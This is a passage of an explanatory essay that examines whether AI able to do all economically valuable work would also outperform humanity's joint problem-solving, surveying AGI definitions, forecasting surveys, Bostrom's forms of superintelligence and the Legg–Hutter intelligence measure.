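# Does AI that can do all economically valuable work imply a problem solver that outperforms humanity?

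## The inference and the premises it needs

Forecasters often define advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by the paid work it could do. The best-known such definition, from the charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) uses a stronger definition, in which AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power.

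People who start from definitions like these can easily go further and infer that if AI can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people, then it can solve problems better than all of humanity working together.

That sentence contains two inferences. The first goes from economically general AI to a general problem solver. Economically general AI is a system, or a set of systems, that can do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. A general problem solver can solve, or learn to solve, a very wide range of problems, including ones nobody prepared it for. The second inference goes from a general problem solver at human level to one that exceeds humanity's joint performance, which is the best that large, well-organised groups of people can achieve on a problem with stated tools and a stated amount of time.

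Either step can fail while the other holds. An AI might keep accounts, fly aircraft and draft contracts to a professional standard and still make no progress on a question that no profession has worked on. Another might match a capable scientist on every problem it tried, familiar or not, and still fall far short of what all scientists achieve together, as any single scientist does.

### AGI, ASI and copies

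The term AGI became popular around the turn of the century among computer scientists who thought their field had grown too narrow. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the term was a reaction to projects such as Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) defines an AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, measured against the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence, or ASI, as exceeding large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

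Economically general AI fits neither term exactly. Surgeons, patent lawyers and research mathematicians all do paid work, so a system that can do all paid work at least as well as these experts is far more capable than the median person. The dispute is over whether it also outperforms large groups of such experts.

Both terms have other meanings. In his early essay *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a lower bar for superintelligence, defining it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Companies and the scientific community do not qualify under that definition, partly because nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". So an AI could be superintelligent in this older sense and still do worse than the scientific community on a hard problem.

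Meanwhile, people have started using "AGI" to mean more capable systems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told the journalist George Musser that many people who now say AGI mean ASI (*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*). Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. The first step of the inference is towards greater generality, and the second is towards a higher level of intelligence.

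A copy is one running instance of an AI model. Developers train a model once, at great expense, to produce a very large set of numbers called weights. Any sufficiently powerful computer can load the weights and run the model, so a thousand such computers can run a thousand copies. Unlike a new surgeon, a new copy needs no schooling, because it starts with everything the model learned in training. An operator can duplicate its working memory too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a powerful AI whose developer could use the training hardware to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the copies may be held back by how slowly the physical world responds. Much of the second step's appeal is that once there is one AI as good as a person, there may soon be a great many.

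### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to the definition that EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes from the book. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

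The forms suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times as fast, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one, unless they found a clever way to complement each other. A collective does best when the work splits into parts that its members can do at the same time.

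Copies of an economically general AI could plausibly amount to either of the first two forms, depending on how fast they run, how many there are and how well they work together. They need not amount to the third, quality superintelligence, because doing every human job well does not require doing anything that humans cannot. Bostrom's bar for a collective superintelligence is also higher than the inference needs. If companies and academic fields count as cognitive systems, a collective superintelligence has to outperform them by a huge margin, whereas the inference only requires outperforming them by any margin.

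Bostrom also distinguished a superintelligence's direct reach, the tasks it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes whatever it could do after building something better. The three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others. Similarly, AI that falls short of humanity might still surpass humanity later through a successor it helped design.

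### Three readings of "implies"

Two people can disagree about the inference simply because they read "implies" differently. On the strictest reading, the conclusion is true by definition, because any economically general AI already outperforms humanity, and no further evidence could matter. On a more modest reading, the conclusion depends on the definition together with facts about the world, such as how cheap the copies are, but is true as soon as the AI exists. On the loosest reading, the inference is a forecast that economically general AI may not outperform humanity when it first appears, but that AI that does is likely to follow within some years.

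Suppose that in 2030 a company has an AI that does every paid job as well as the people who do it, and can afford to run 50,000 copies. An economist notes that the definition of such an AI includes nothing about humanity as a whole. Nor would the company's AI outperform humanity in 2030, because 50,000 good workers only make a large corporation. But the economist expects the cost of a copy to halve every year, so that by 2040 the same budget would pay for about 51 million copies, which would probably outdo humanity if well organised. The economist can therefore accept the forecast and reject both of the stronger readings without contradiction.

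If the conclusion is true by definition, it is also true in fact, and without delay, as long as the words keep their meaning, but often their meaning changes. The online essay Keep the Future Human defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can also acquire new skills. It describes this as the intelligence that large collections of top experts would have if combined. Most of the conclusion follows from that definition, but only for "full" AGI. It does not carry over to Restrepo's kind of AGI, which is not defined by comparison to large groups of people.

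### The premises

The conclusion must therefore depend on premises about the world when "economically general AI" is meant in the plain sense. The first step, from paid work to general problem-solving, needs two such premises.

1. The work covered includes future and unpaid problems. Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects that work stops being so valuable once machines do it, and that people then find new valuable work, as they did after leaving agriculture. An AI that can do every job on today's payrolls might not be able to do the new ones. And for plenty of hard problems nobody is paying for an answer at all.
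2. Skill at known work carries over to new problems. A paid task usually comes with past examples and some way to tell good work from bad. An open problem may come with neither.

The second step, from human level to beyond humanity, needs three more.

3. Enough copies can run at a bearable cost. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog, has an estimate on the high side: the computing power that creates the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The estimate assumes that training such a system costs far more than running it.
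4. Copies combine into something more than separate workers. A thousand copies can serve a thousand customers without exchanging a word. To design one aircraft they would have to divide up the work, pass on results and catch each other's mistakes.
5. Nothing outside thinking holds the result back. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, it takes five years, however clever the people or machines that planned it. Such a part of a project is a bottleneck: it limits the whole, and more thinking does not speed it up.

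If one of these premises is false, the conclusion may still be true, but this argument no longer supports it. A forecaster who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance and treats them as independent would put the chance that all five are true at 0.8⁵, or about 33%. But they are probably not independent. Cheaper computing, for example, would allow more copies and let each copy spend longer on an unfamiliar problem. If the five were always either all true or all false, the joint probability would be 80%, so this forecaster's joint probability is probably between the two.

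An alternative route to the same conclusion requires less of the initial AI. AI research is paid work, so economically general AI can do it by definition, even if it can't solve problems that nobody pays for. It could develop a better AI, which could develop a better one still, until some later system exceeds humanity's joint performance. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. In *What comes after AGI?*, Tim Genewein (2026) lists it as one of four pathways from AGI to ASI, along with larger models and more data, new technological paradigms, and better coordination between AI agents. Because the process takes time, it can support only the forecast reading of "implies". Costs and bottlenecks apply to AI research as well, and this route also needs its own premise that each round of improvement makes the next one possible before the returns run out.

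### One date for two milestones

This matters to forecasters because people often read a date for one milestone as a date for the other. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said at Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", a common name for runaway AI progress far past the human level. He also said, in an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner. Someone who reads both remarks in one news story could easily conclude that he expects superintelligence in four years, when his estimate was for AGI.

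Sometimes it is unclear which milestone a speaker means. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement came with a particular definition, test or threshold.

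The resulting error can be large. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of economically general AI by 2032, and a 33% chance that all five premises hold at that point, this argument supports a probability of about 17% for AI that outperforms humanity by 2032. A reader who treats the two milestones as one would take that probability to be 50%.

Researchers at the same company reach different conclusions about the inference. Genewein and colleagues lean towards it because they think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least when considering collectives of AIs. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, resist it with an economic model in which teams of people with complementary skills can outperform AI that is more capable than the average human. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is an author of both papers.

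## Decide what "all economically valuable work" covers

People who expect AI to do "all economically valuable work" may mean software that does office jobs about as well as a typical employee, or a system that beats the leading expert in every occupation and costs less than the expert's salary. The step from paid work to general problem-solving is much easier to defend for the second system.

### How work became the measure

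Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, gave one of the earliest definitions of AGI. It defined AGI as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and is usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud's examples include running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle.

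Gubrud drew a version of the inference. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability," he wrote, because such a machine would not get tired and would have direct access to databases and fast calculation. Its owners could also copy it without putting each copy through a 20-year education, and network the copies to work on large problems. But Gubrud defined AGI as able to acquire and reason with general knowledge, which is already much of what a general problem solver needs. Later definitions based on work mostly omit that requirement.

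In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, with an "employment test". As the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes him, a program passes if it can do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), Nilsson then relaxed the test so that a job counts if people could automate it, even if they haven't. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

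MIRI proposed making the test concrete with a fixed list of important jobs and an exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. No single person could pass a long list of such exams, so MIRI admitted the test is a bit unfair to the machine.

The definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a higher standard than Nilsson's because the AI must be highly autonomous and outperform humans, but it covers only "most" economically valuable work. It doesn't list jobs, set a date or limit the cost. A newer set of OpenAI principles, described in heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), puts less weight on AGI.

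OpenAI has also used a financial measure. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes leaked documents in which OpenAI and its investor Microsoft tied the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits. A company could earn that much from a popular product that can't do any whole job, so profit is a poor measure of what the AI can do.

Restrepo's definition, the "all work" version, has an exact form. In Restrepo's model, the amount of each kind of work that gets done is

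work done = human labour + computing ÷ α

where α is the amount of computing it takes to replace one unit of human labour. Each kind of work has its own α. If α is infinite, no amount of computing can do the work. AGI exists once α is finite for every kind of work.

For example, let α be 10 for an hour of bookkeeping and 10 million for an hour of psychotherapy. Ten million units of computing can then do either a million hours of bookkeeping or one hour of therapy. That is an absurd amount of computing for an hour of therapy, but the economy still has AGI by Restrepo's definition. Restrepo himself uses therapy as a hard case, and argues that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. His definition also covers physical work, with computers controlling the machinery. He reserves the word "superintelligence" for an AGI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence,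 so his definition of AGI does not include outperforming humanity at solving problems.

### Which year's work?

Togelius objects that people find new valuable work once machines take over the old. This objection applies to all of these definitions unless they specify a date. He points out that nobody a thousand years ago could have imagined a rheumatologist or a management consultant, and he finds it "preposterous" to claim that a technology would beat people at work they invented in response to it.

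The problem also arises when the definition is applied to the past. Togelius imagines taking a large language model to the distant past, along with a computer and a big battery. It could give advice, but it couldn't milk a cow or bring in the harvest, and a poor farming society can support only a few advisers. The model would therefore do much less of the valuable work there than it does today. He concludes that the definition is relative to a particular time and culture.

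Mechanised farming shows how much the date matters. Suppose someone in 1800 wants to know how important farm machines will be, and asks what share of today's economy consists of mechanised farming. Say, in round numbers, that half of all work in 1800 is farm work, modern machines can do 90% of it, and farming is now 1% of the economy. The machines can then do 45% of all the work of 1800, but they account for at most 1% of today's economy. Someone who heard only the second number would think farm machines had hardly mattered, when they had freed almost half the workforce to do other things. But it would also be odd to say today that tractors do 45% of all work.

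One way to repair the definition is to fix the list of work at a date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked only about tasks that people were being paid to do at the time. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), compares AI with professionals as they performed in 2025. A fixed list keeps the standard from changing, but an AI could meet it and still be useless at whatever jobs come next, so meeting it is only indirect evidence about how the AI would handle new problems.

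Alternatively, "all economically valuable work" could include occupations that appear as the economy adjusts to the AI. If people invent a new occupation and remain better at it than the AI, then the AI cannot yet do all valuable work. An AI that met this demanding standard would have to learn new kinds of work as they appeared, which is much of what a general problem solver does. But nobody could confirm in advance that an AI met it, because the list of future occupations has no end.

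Counting after adjustment works less well for "most" than for "all". If an AI did every job a remote worker can do, at almost no cost, remote work would become so cheap that most of the money might go to people who work with their hands. The AI would then not count as doing "most" valuable work, despite its extraordinary ability. Conversely, a century of ordinary automation might eventually do more than half of valuable work without anyone building a remarkable machine.

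Togelius's history is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the survival of human jobs would not show that machines were incapable of doing them. Suppose an hour of computing produces $1,000 worth of chip design or $50 worth of garden planning, and an hour of a person's time produces $10 or $30 worth. The AI is better at both, but its owner will use it to design chips, and the person will plan gardens. In Restrepo's model too, people may go on working after AGI because computing is scarce.

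Earlier machines were also narrow. A combine harvester could not learn a different job when the farm work ran out, whereas an AI might learn the new job before people did. Togelius is right that a definition needs a date, but his argument doesn't show that people will always be better at new work.

### Most work or all of it

AI could become able to do most economically valuable work decades before it can do all of it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people were paid for, and would be able to do 60% by 2028. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068.

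For many economic purposes, doing most of the work is enough. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, compares AGI to a word processor, a product that does a set of tasks well enough that employers stop hiring people to do them by hand. Word processors transformed offices without doing everything a 1960s secretary did.

The inference needs more than that, because the tasks the AI can't do might be the ones that matter. If one worker in a hundred does research, an AI could do 99% of jobs and none of the research jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition covers every occupation that is mainly non-physical, but requires the AI to do only 90% of the non-physical tasks in each. An AI might do a mathematician's teaching, refereeing, literature searches and writing up of results well without ever finding a proof.

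How much work an AI can do also depends on whether one counts by pay or by number of jobs. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed an "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe. An AI passes for a given job if it does the work and an employer hires it without knowing it is an AI. Mann would call AI transformative once it passes for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. In a town with one surgeon who earns $500,000 a year and ten cleaners who earn $50,000 each, an AI that replaces only the surgeon does 50% of the work by pay but 9% by number of jobs.

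Only the "all" version guarantees that AI can do research, and therefore only that version says anything definite about hard problems.

### Physical work, skill, cost and the number of systems

Many definitions leave out physical work. METR's *AGI*, a short guide from an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines AGI as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects lasting months. Excluding physical work makes almost no difference for pure mathematics, but it is a serious limitation for medicine, since an AI that can't do lab work needs a person for every experiment. A definition limited to cognitive work therefore supports conclusions about problems that thought and computation can settle. One that includes physical work would also cover running the laboratory, though the experiments might take just as long.

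Definitions often leave the required level of skill vague. Fletcher and Khan observe that those from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could all refer to the best human, an average one or one picked at random. Google DeepMind has avoided the choice by defining five levels of AGI. In METR's summary, the lowest matches unskilled people and the highest outperforms all skilled people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), includes one definition that covers AI that does most professions at least as well as a typical human. Another, "top human-expert dominating AI", requires AI to match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

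The difference is large in research, where a typical mathematician publishes sound papers but never settles a famous problem. AI at the typical level would produce more ordinary research, while AI at the top level could attempt whatever the best individuals attempt. The definition of top human-expert dominating AI also includes the ability to learn new skills, so part of the step to general problem-solving is an assumption, as it is with Gubrud's AGI.

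The number of AI workers anyone can use depends on their cost. Restrepo allows any finite cost, while the Forecasting Research Institute allows up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour. A laboratory that spends $200 million a year on 1,000 researchers at $200,000 each could instead pay for 200 AI researchers at five times the human cost, or 10,000 at a tenth of it. AI that is capable at any cost supports the claim that a machine can do the work, but an argument that relies on large numbers of copies needs the AI to be cheap.

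Finally, the work might be done by one system or by thousands. OpenAI's definition uses the plural "systems". MIRI describes a "Kludge AI" that combines many of the best narrow programs, and is superhuman at a few tasks but terrible at most. If the kludge were extended to include a separate program for each of 1,000 occupations, it could do all the work on the list but be unable to do a 1,001st occupation. A single system that had learned all 1,000 would be much better evidence that it could learn another, but not proof, because its developers might have trained it on each occupation separately.

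### Every task or every occupation

In the best-known survey of AI researchers, forecasts depended strongly on how the question was worded. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked 1,714 respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", which exists when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

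For both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Each respondent gave three date-probability pairs. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

The average forecast was a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and a 50% chance of them doing every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

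The gap also appeared in other surveys. The dates were 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey, and 2061 and 2136 in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report on the 2016 survey of 352 researchers, had already reported much later forecasts for full automation.

These answers are hard to reconcile if occupations consist of tasks. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so full automation should arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. They note that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking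 about specific jobs, such as surgery, may make people more cautious than reading the words "every task".

In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested two more explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work only when they considered occupations, or they may have assumed that automation requires employers to adopt the machines. Sarma and colleagues make the second mistake when they describe full automation in this survey as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excluded.

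Even the form of the question had a large effect. Respondents who gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence by a fixed year reached 50% after 34 years, while those who gave the year for a fixed probability reached it after 17. The survey is therefore weak evidence about when either milestone will arrive, and its forecasts are now three years old. It is better evidence that AI researchers distinguish "all tasks" from "all jobs".

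The preprint also lists the occupations that respondents expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the life, physical and social sciences (77). If the respondents are right, AI could do most work well before it could do the jobs closest to unsolved problems.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a newer survey between April 20 and May 11, 2026, that defines AGI by both tasks and occupations. An AI system qualifies if it is commercially available, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

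The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that this agreement happens, a forecaster who held exactly the experts' median views would give only a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%.

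The 2050 date and the 2047 date for "every task" are for different machines, even though they are close. The newer definition excludes physical work and a tenth of the remaining tasks, and it allows the AI to cost more than people. It also replaces the older pair of questions with a single one, so the answers can't show whether the gap between tasks and occupations has closed.

### Five definitions compared

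The table lists the definitions only roughly from weakest to strongest, since Restrepo's covers more work than the Forecasting Research Institute's but has a lower standard of skill and no cost limit.

| Definition | Work covered | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mann's Economic Turing Test | Half of jobs, weighted by pay | An employer hires the AI without knowing what it is | Not stated |
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Better than "humans" | Not stated |
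| Forecasting Research Institute | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | At most five times human labour |
| Restrepo | All work, including physical work | Can replace human labour | Any finite amount |
| Grace and colleagues, "every task" | Every task | Better than human workers | Lower than human workers |

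From here on, "economically general AI" means Restrepo's version with two details filled in. The work is whatever people are paid to do when the AI arrives, and the standard is a skilled professional in each occupation. The AI may be one system or several, and it may be expensive.

A stronger definition would make the inference easier only by assuming part of the conclusion. If the work included all future occupations, the AI would by definition be able to learn new work. If the AI had to be cheaper than people, it would be much easier to argue that enough copies would exist to rival humanity. But a definition that required only "most" work would be too weak, because an AI could meet it without being able to do any research.

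## Decide what counts as general problem-solving

The phrase "general problem solver" is older than any of these definitions of AGI. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon gave a computer program this name in 1957, and Newell and Simon described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958). According to *GPS*, a chapter in Peter Norvig's textbook on AI programming, they envisioned a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it.

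The program compared its current situation with the goal, found a difference, and looked in a table for an action that would reduce it. For example, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle requires moving a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The largest disc started on the wrong peg, so the program tried to move it. Smaller discs were in the way, so the program made moving them a new goal, and it kept setting goals like this until it reached a move it could make immediately.

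Before the program could start, people had to give it the possible states, the actions that turn one state into another, and the table that connects differences with actions, according to UT Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*. All of this was specific to one area, and whoever wrote it for a new area had already done much of the thinking. Even with a good table, the search soon became too large to complete. If ten actions are possible at each step, a 20-step solution is one of 10²⁰ sequences. The program could solve puzzles like the Towers of Hanoi, but no real-world problems.

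Anyone who calls a system general therefore has to say which problems it should be able to solve and how much help it may have.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most ambitious definition of general problem-solving in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They count every problem that a computer could pose, and the only help they allow the solver is a running score.

"Universal Intelligence: A Definition of Machine Intelligence" starts from psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, many of which mention adapting to new situations. It condenses them into one sentence, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments," and then turns that sentence into a mathematical definition.

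An agent, which could be a person or a program, takes turns with an environment. On each turn the environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent does not know the rules in advance. In Legg and Hutter's example, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many heads will come up, keeping both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one head. If the coins are heavily biased, a good player notices after some rounds and switches to zero or two. With a little imagination, almost any game, test or job can be described this way.

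The agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of how well it does in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
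- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

K is called Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a very short program can print it. For a long random string, the shortest program is usually about as long as the string.

Simple environments get more weight for two reasons. One is that there are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The other is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four terms, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that an agent that bets on 10 comes out ahead on average,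 even if it sometimes loses.

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with elaborate rules is complex, but it is very easy if the agent gets the full reward whatever it does.

Deep Blue, the chess program, scores very low on this measure because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. Legg and Hutter compare it to a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and repeats that action nine times out of ten. The learner would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher because it can pick up elementary patterns in almost any environment. They also point out that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would need people to reprogram it.

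### Three environments and two agents

A toy case shows how an agent can do better at paid work and still score lower. Suppose only three environments exist. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent has to alternate between the buttons to get the reward. The third is bookkeeping, the only one anybody would pay a wage for. The specialist is a perfect bookkeeper but presses buttons more or less at random, while the learner masters both button environments but does the bookkeeping more or less at random.

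| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 2 | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Alternate buttons | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bookkeeping | 5 | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The specialist scores 0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.03125, or about 0.07. The learner scores 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.003, or about 0.20, nearly three times as much. A program for real bookkeeping would be far longer than five bits, so bookkeeping's true weight would be tiny.

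But the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, the specialist averages 0.40 and the learner 0.37. If the weights are based on wages, the specialist wins by 1.0 to 0.1. Someone who doubts that simplicity is the right basis for the weights therefore has no reason to accept the ranking. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes this kind of objection. It supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the motivation for the formula.

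The scores also depend on the choice of programming language. In a language with a built-in command for bookkeeping, K for bookkeeping might be 1 instead of 5, giving it a weight of 1/2. The specialist would then score 0.54 and the learner 0.25. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the language can change the ranking, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and reasonably simple languages.

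### AIXI, the upper limit

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a purely theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives each a prior probability of 2^(−K). After each observation, it updates these probabilities, works through all possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores when exploring is likely to increase later reward, and stops once it is sure enough of its environment.

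Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. Programs can approximate it, but Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for even steady improvements in intelligence.

AIXI, too, can lose to a specialist at the specialist's own task, because it is best only on a weighted average across environments. Genewein and colleagues add that the fair comparison is with a method of learning, and that one should give AIXI the same training data before comparing it with a trained language model.

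AIXI shows that intelligence in this sense has an upper limit, but not how close people are to it. Legg and Hutter don't know how a human would score. They suspect the score might not be especially high, because much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. A high score would also be weak evidence that an AI could cure a particular disease, because that task is only one of the infinitely many environments that count towards the score.

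Genewein and colleagues suggest restricting the measure to tasks of "current and future human interest", or giving those tasks more weight. A strict restriction would make the score about problems that somebody wants to solve, but it would give up many of the guarantees that mathematicians have proved for AIXI.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

The Legg–Hutter score depends on how much reward an agent collects and does not adjust for what its designers built into it. In 2019, AI researcher François Chollet proposed a different measure, defining intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted in Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). His measure accounts for what was built into the system, how much practice it got, and how different the new tasks are from what it had met before.

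If two programs become equally good at a new card game, but one needs 200 practice games and the other needs two million, a test of skill would give them the same score. Chollet's measure would rate the first far higher. If its developers had built in the winning strategy, though, it would lose that advantage because it would have learned hardly anything.

The definition of economically general AI covers only skill, so a system trained separately on every occupation could meet it and still score poorly on Chollet's measure.

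Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether an AI must do tasks or learn them, and by which tasks count. The tasks can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Economically general AI does important things that humans can do, while a general problem solver learns important things, whether or not any human can do them yet. The first step of the inference therefore has to show that an AI that can do important human tasks can also learn important tasks, including ones no human can do yet.

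### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Ten abilities from the theory each count for 10% of the total score, so breadth counts for more than brilliance in one area.

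| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and composing texts | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and updating a list of digits | 2% | 4% |
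| Long-term memory storage | Retaining a user's corrections over time | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Seeing what is wrong with a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a beat | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading speed, reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Developers have long since replaced both models, so their scores are out of date. The equal weights matter more here, because they make on-the-spot reasoning only a tenth of the total. On-the-spot reasoning means solving problems that habit and prior knowledge don't cover, and it is the ability closest to general problem-solving. A system with none of it could in principle score 90%. The score of zero for storing new memories also matters, because it is hard to learn an unfamiliar subject over several months without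 retaining what you learn.

Hendrycks and colleagues say they are defining "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They test what a well-educated individual can typically do, and leave out the combined specialised know-how of all such people. An AI that scored 100% might be no more able to perform surgery than a history graduate. Economically general AI would have that know-how by definition, but it might lack a person's ability to acquire more.

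### The case that nothing is fully general

No problem solver is general if "general" means good at every possible problem. The best-known argument for this is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that any two search methods have the same average performance over all possible problems, provided every problem is weighted equally and neither method looks in the same place twice.

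If each of 100 closed boxes either holds a prize or is empty, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements. When all of them are equally likely, every closed box has a 50% chance of holding a prize, whatever the opened boxes contained, so a clever searcher can't expect to find prizes faster than one who opens boxes at random.

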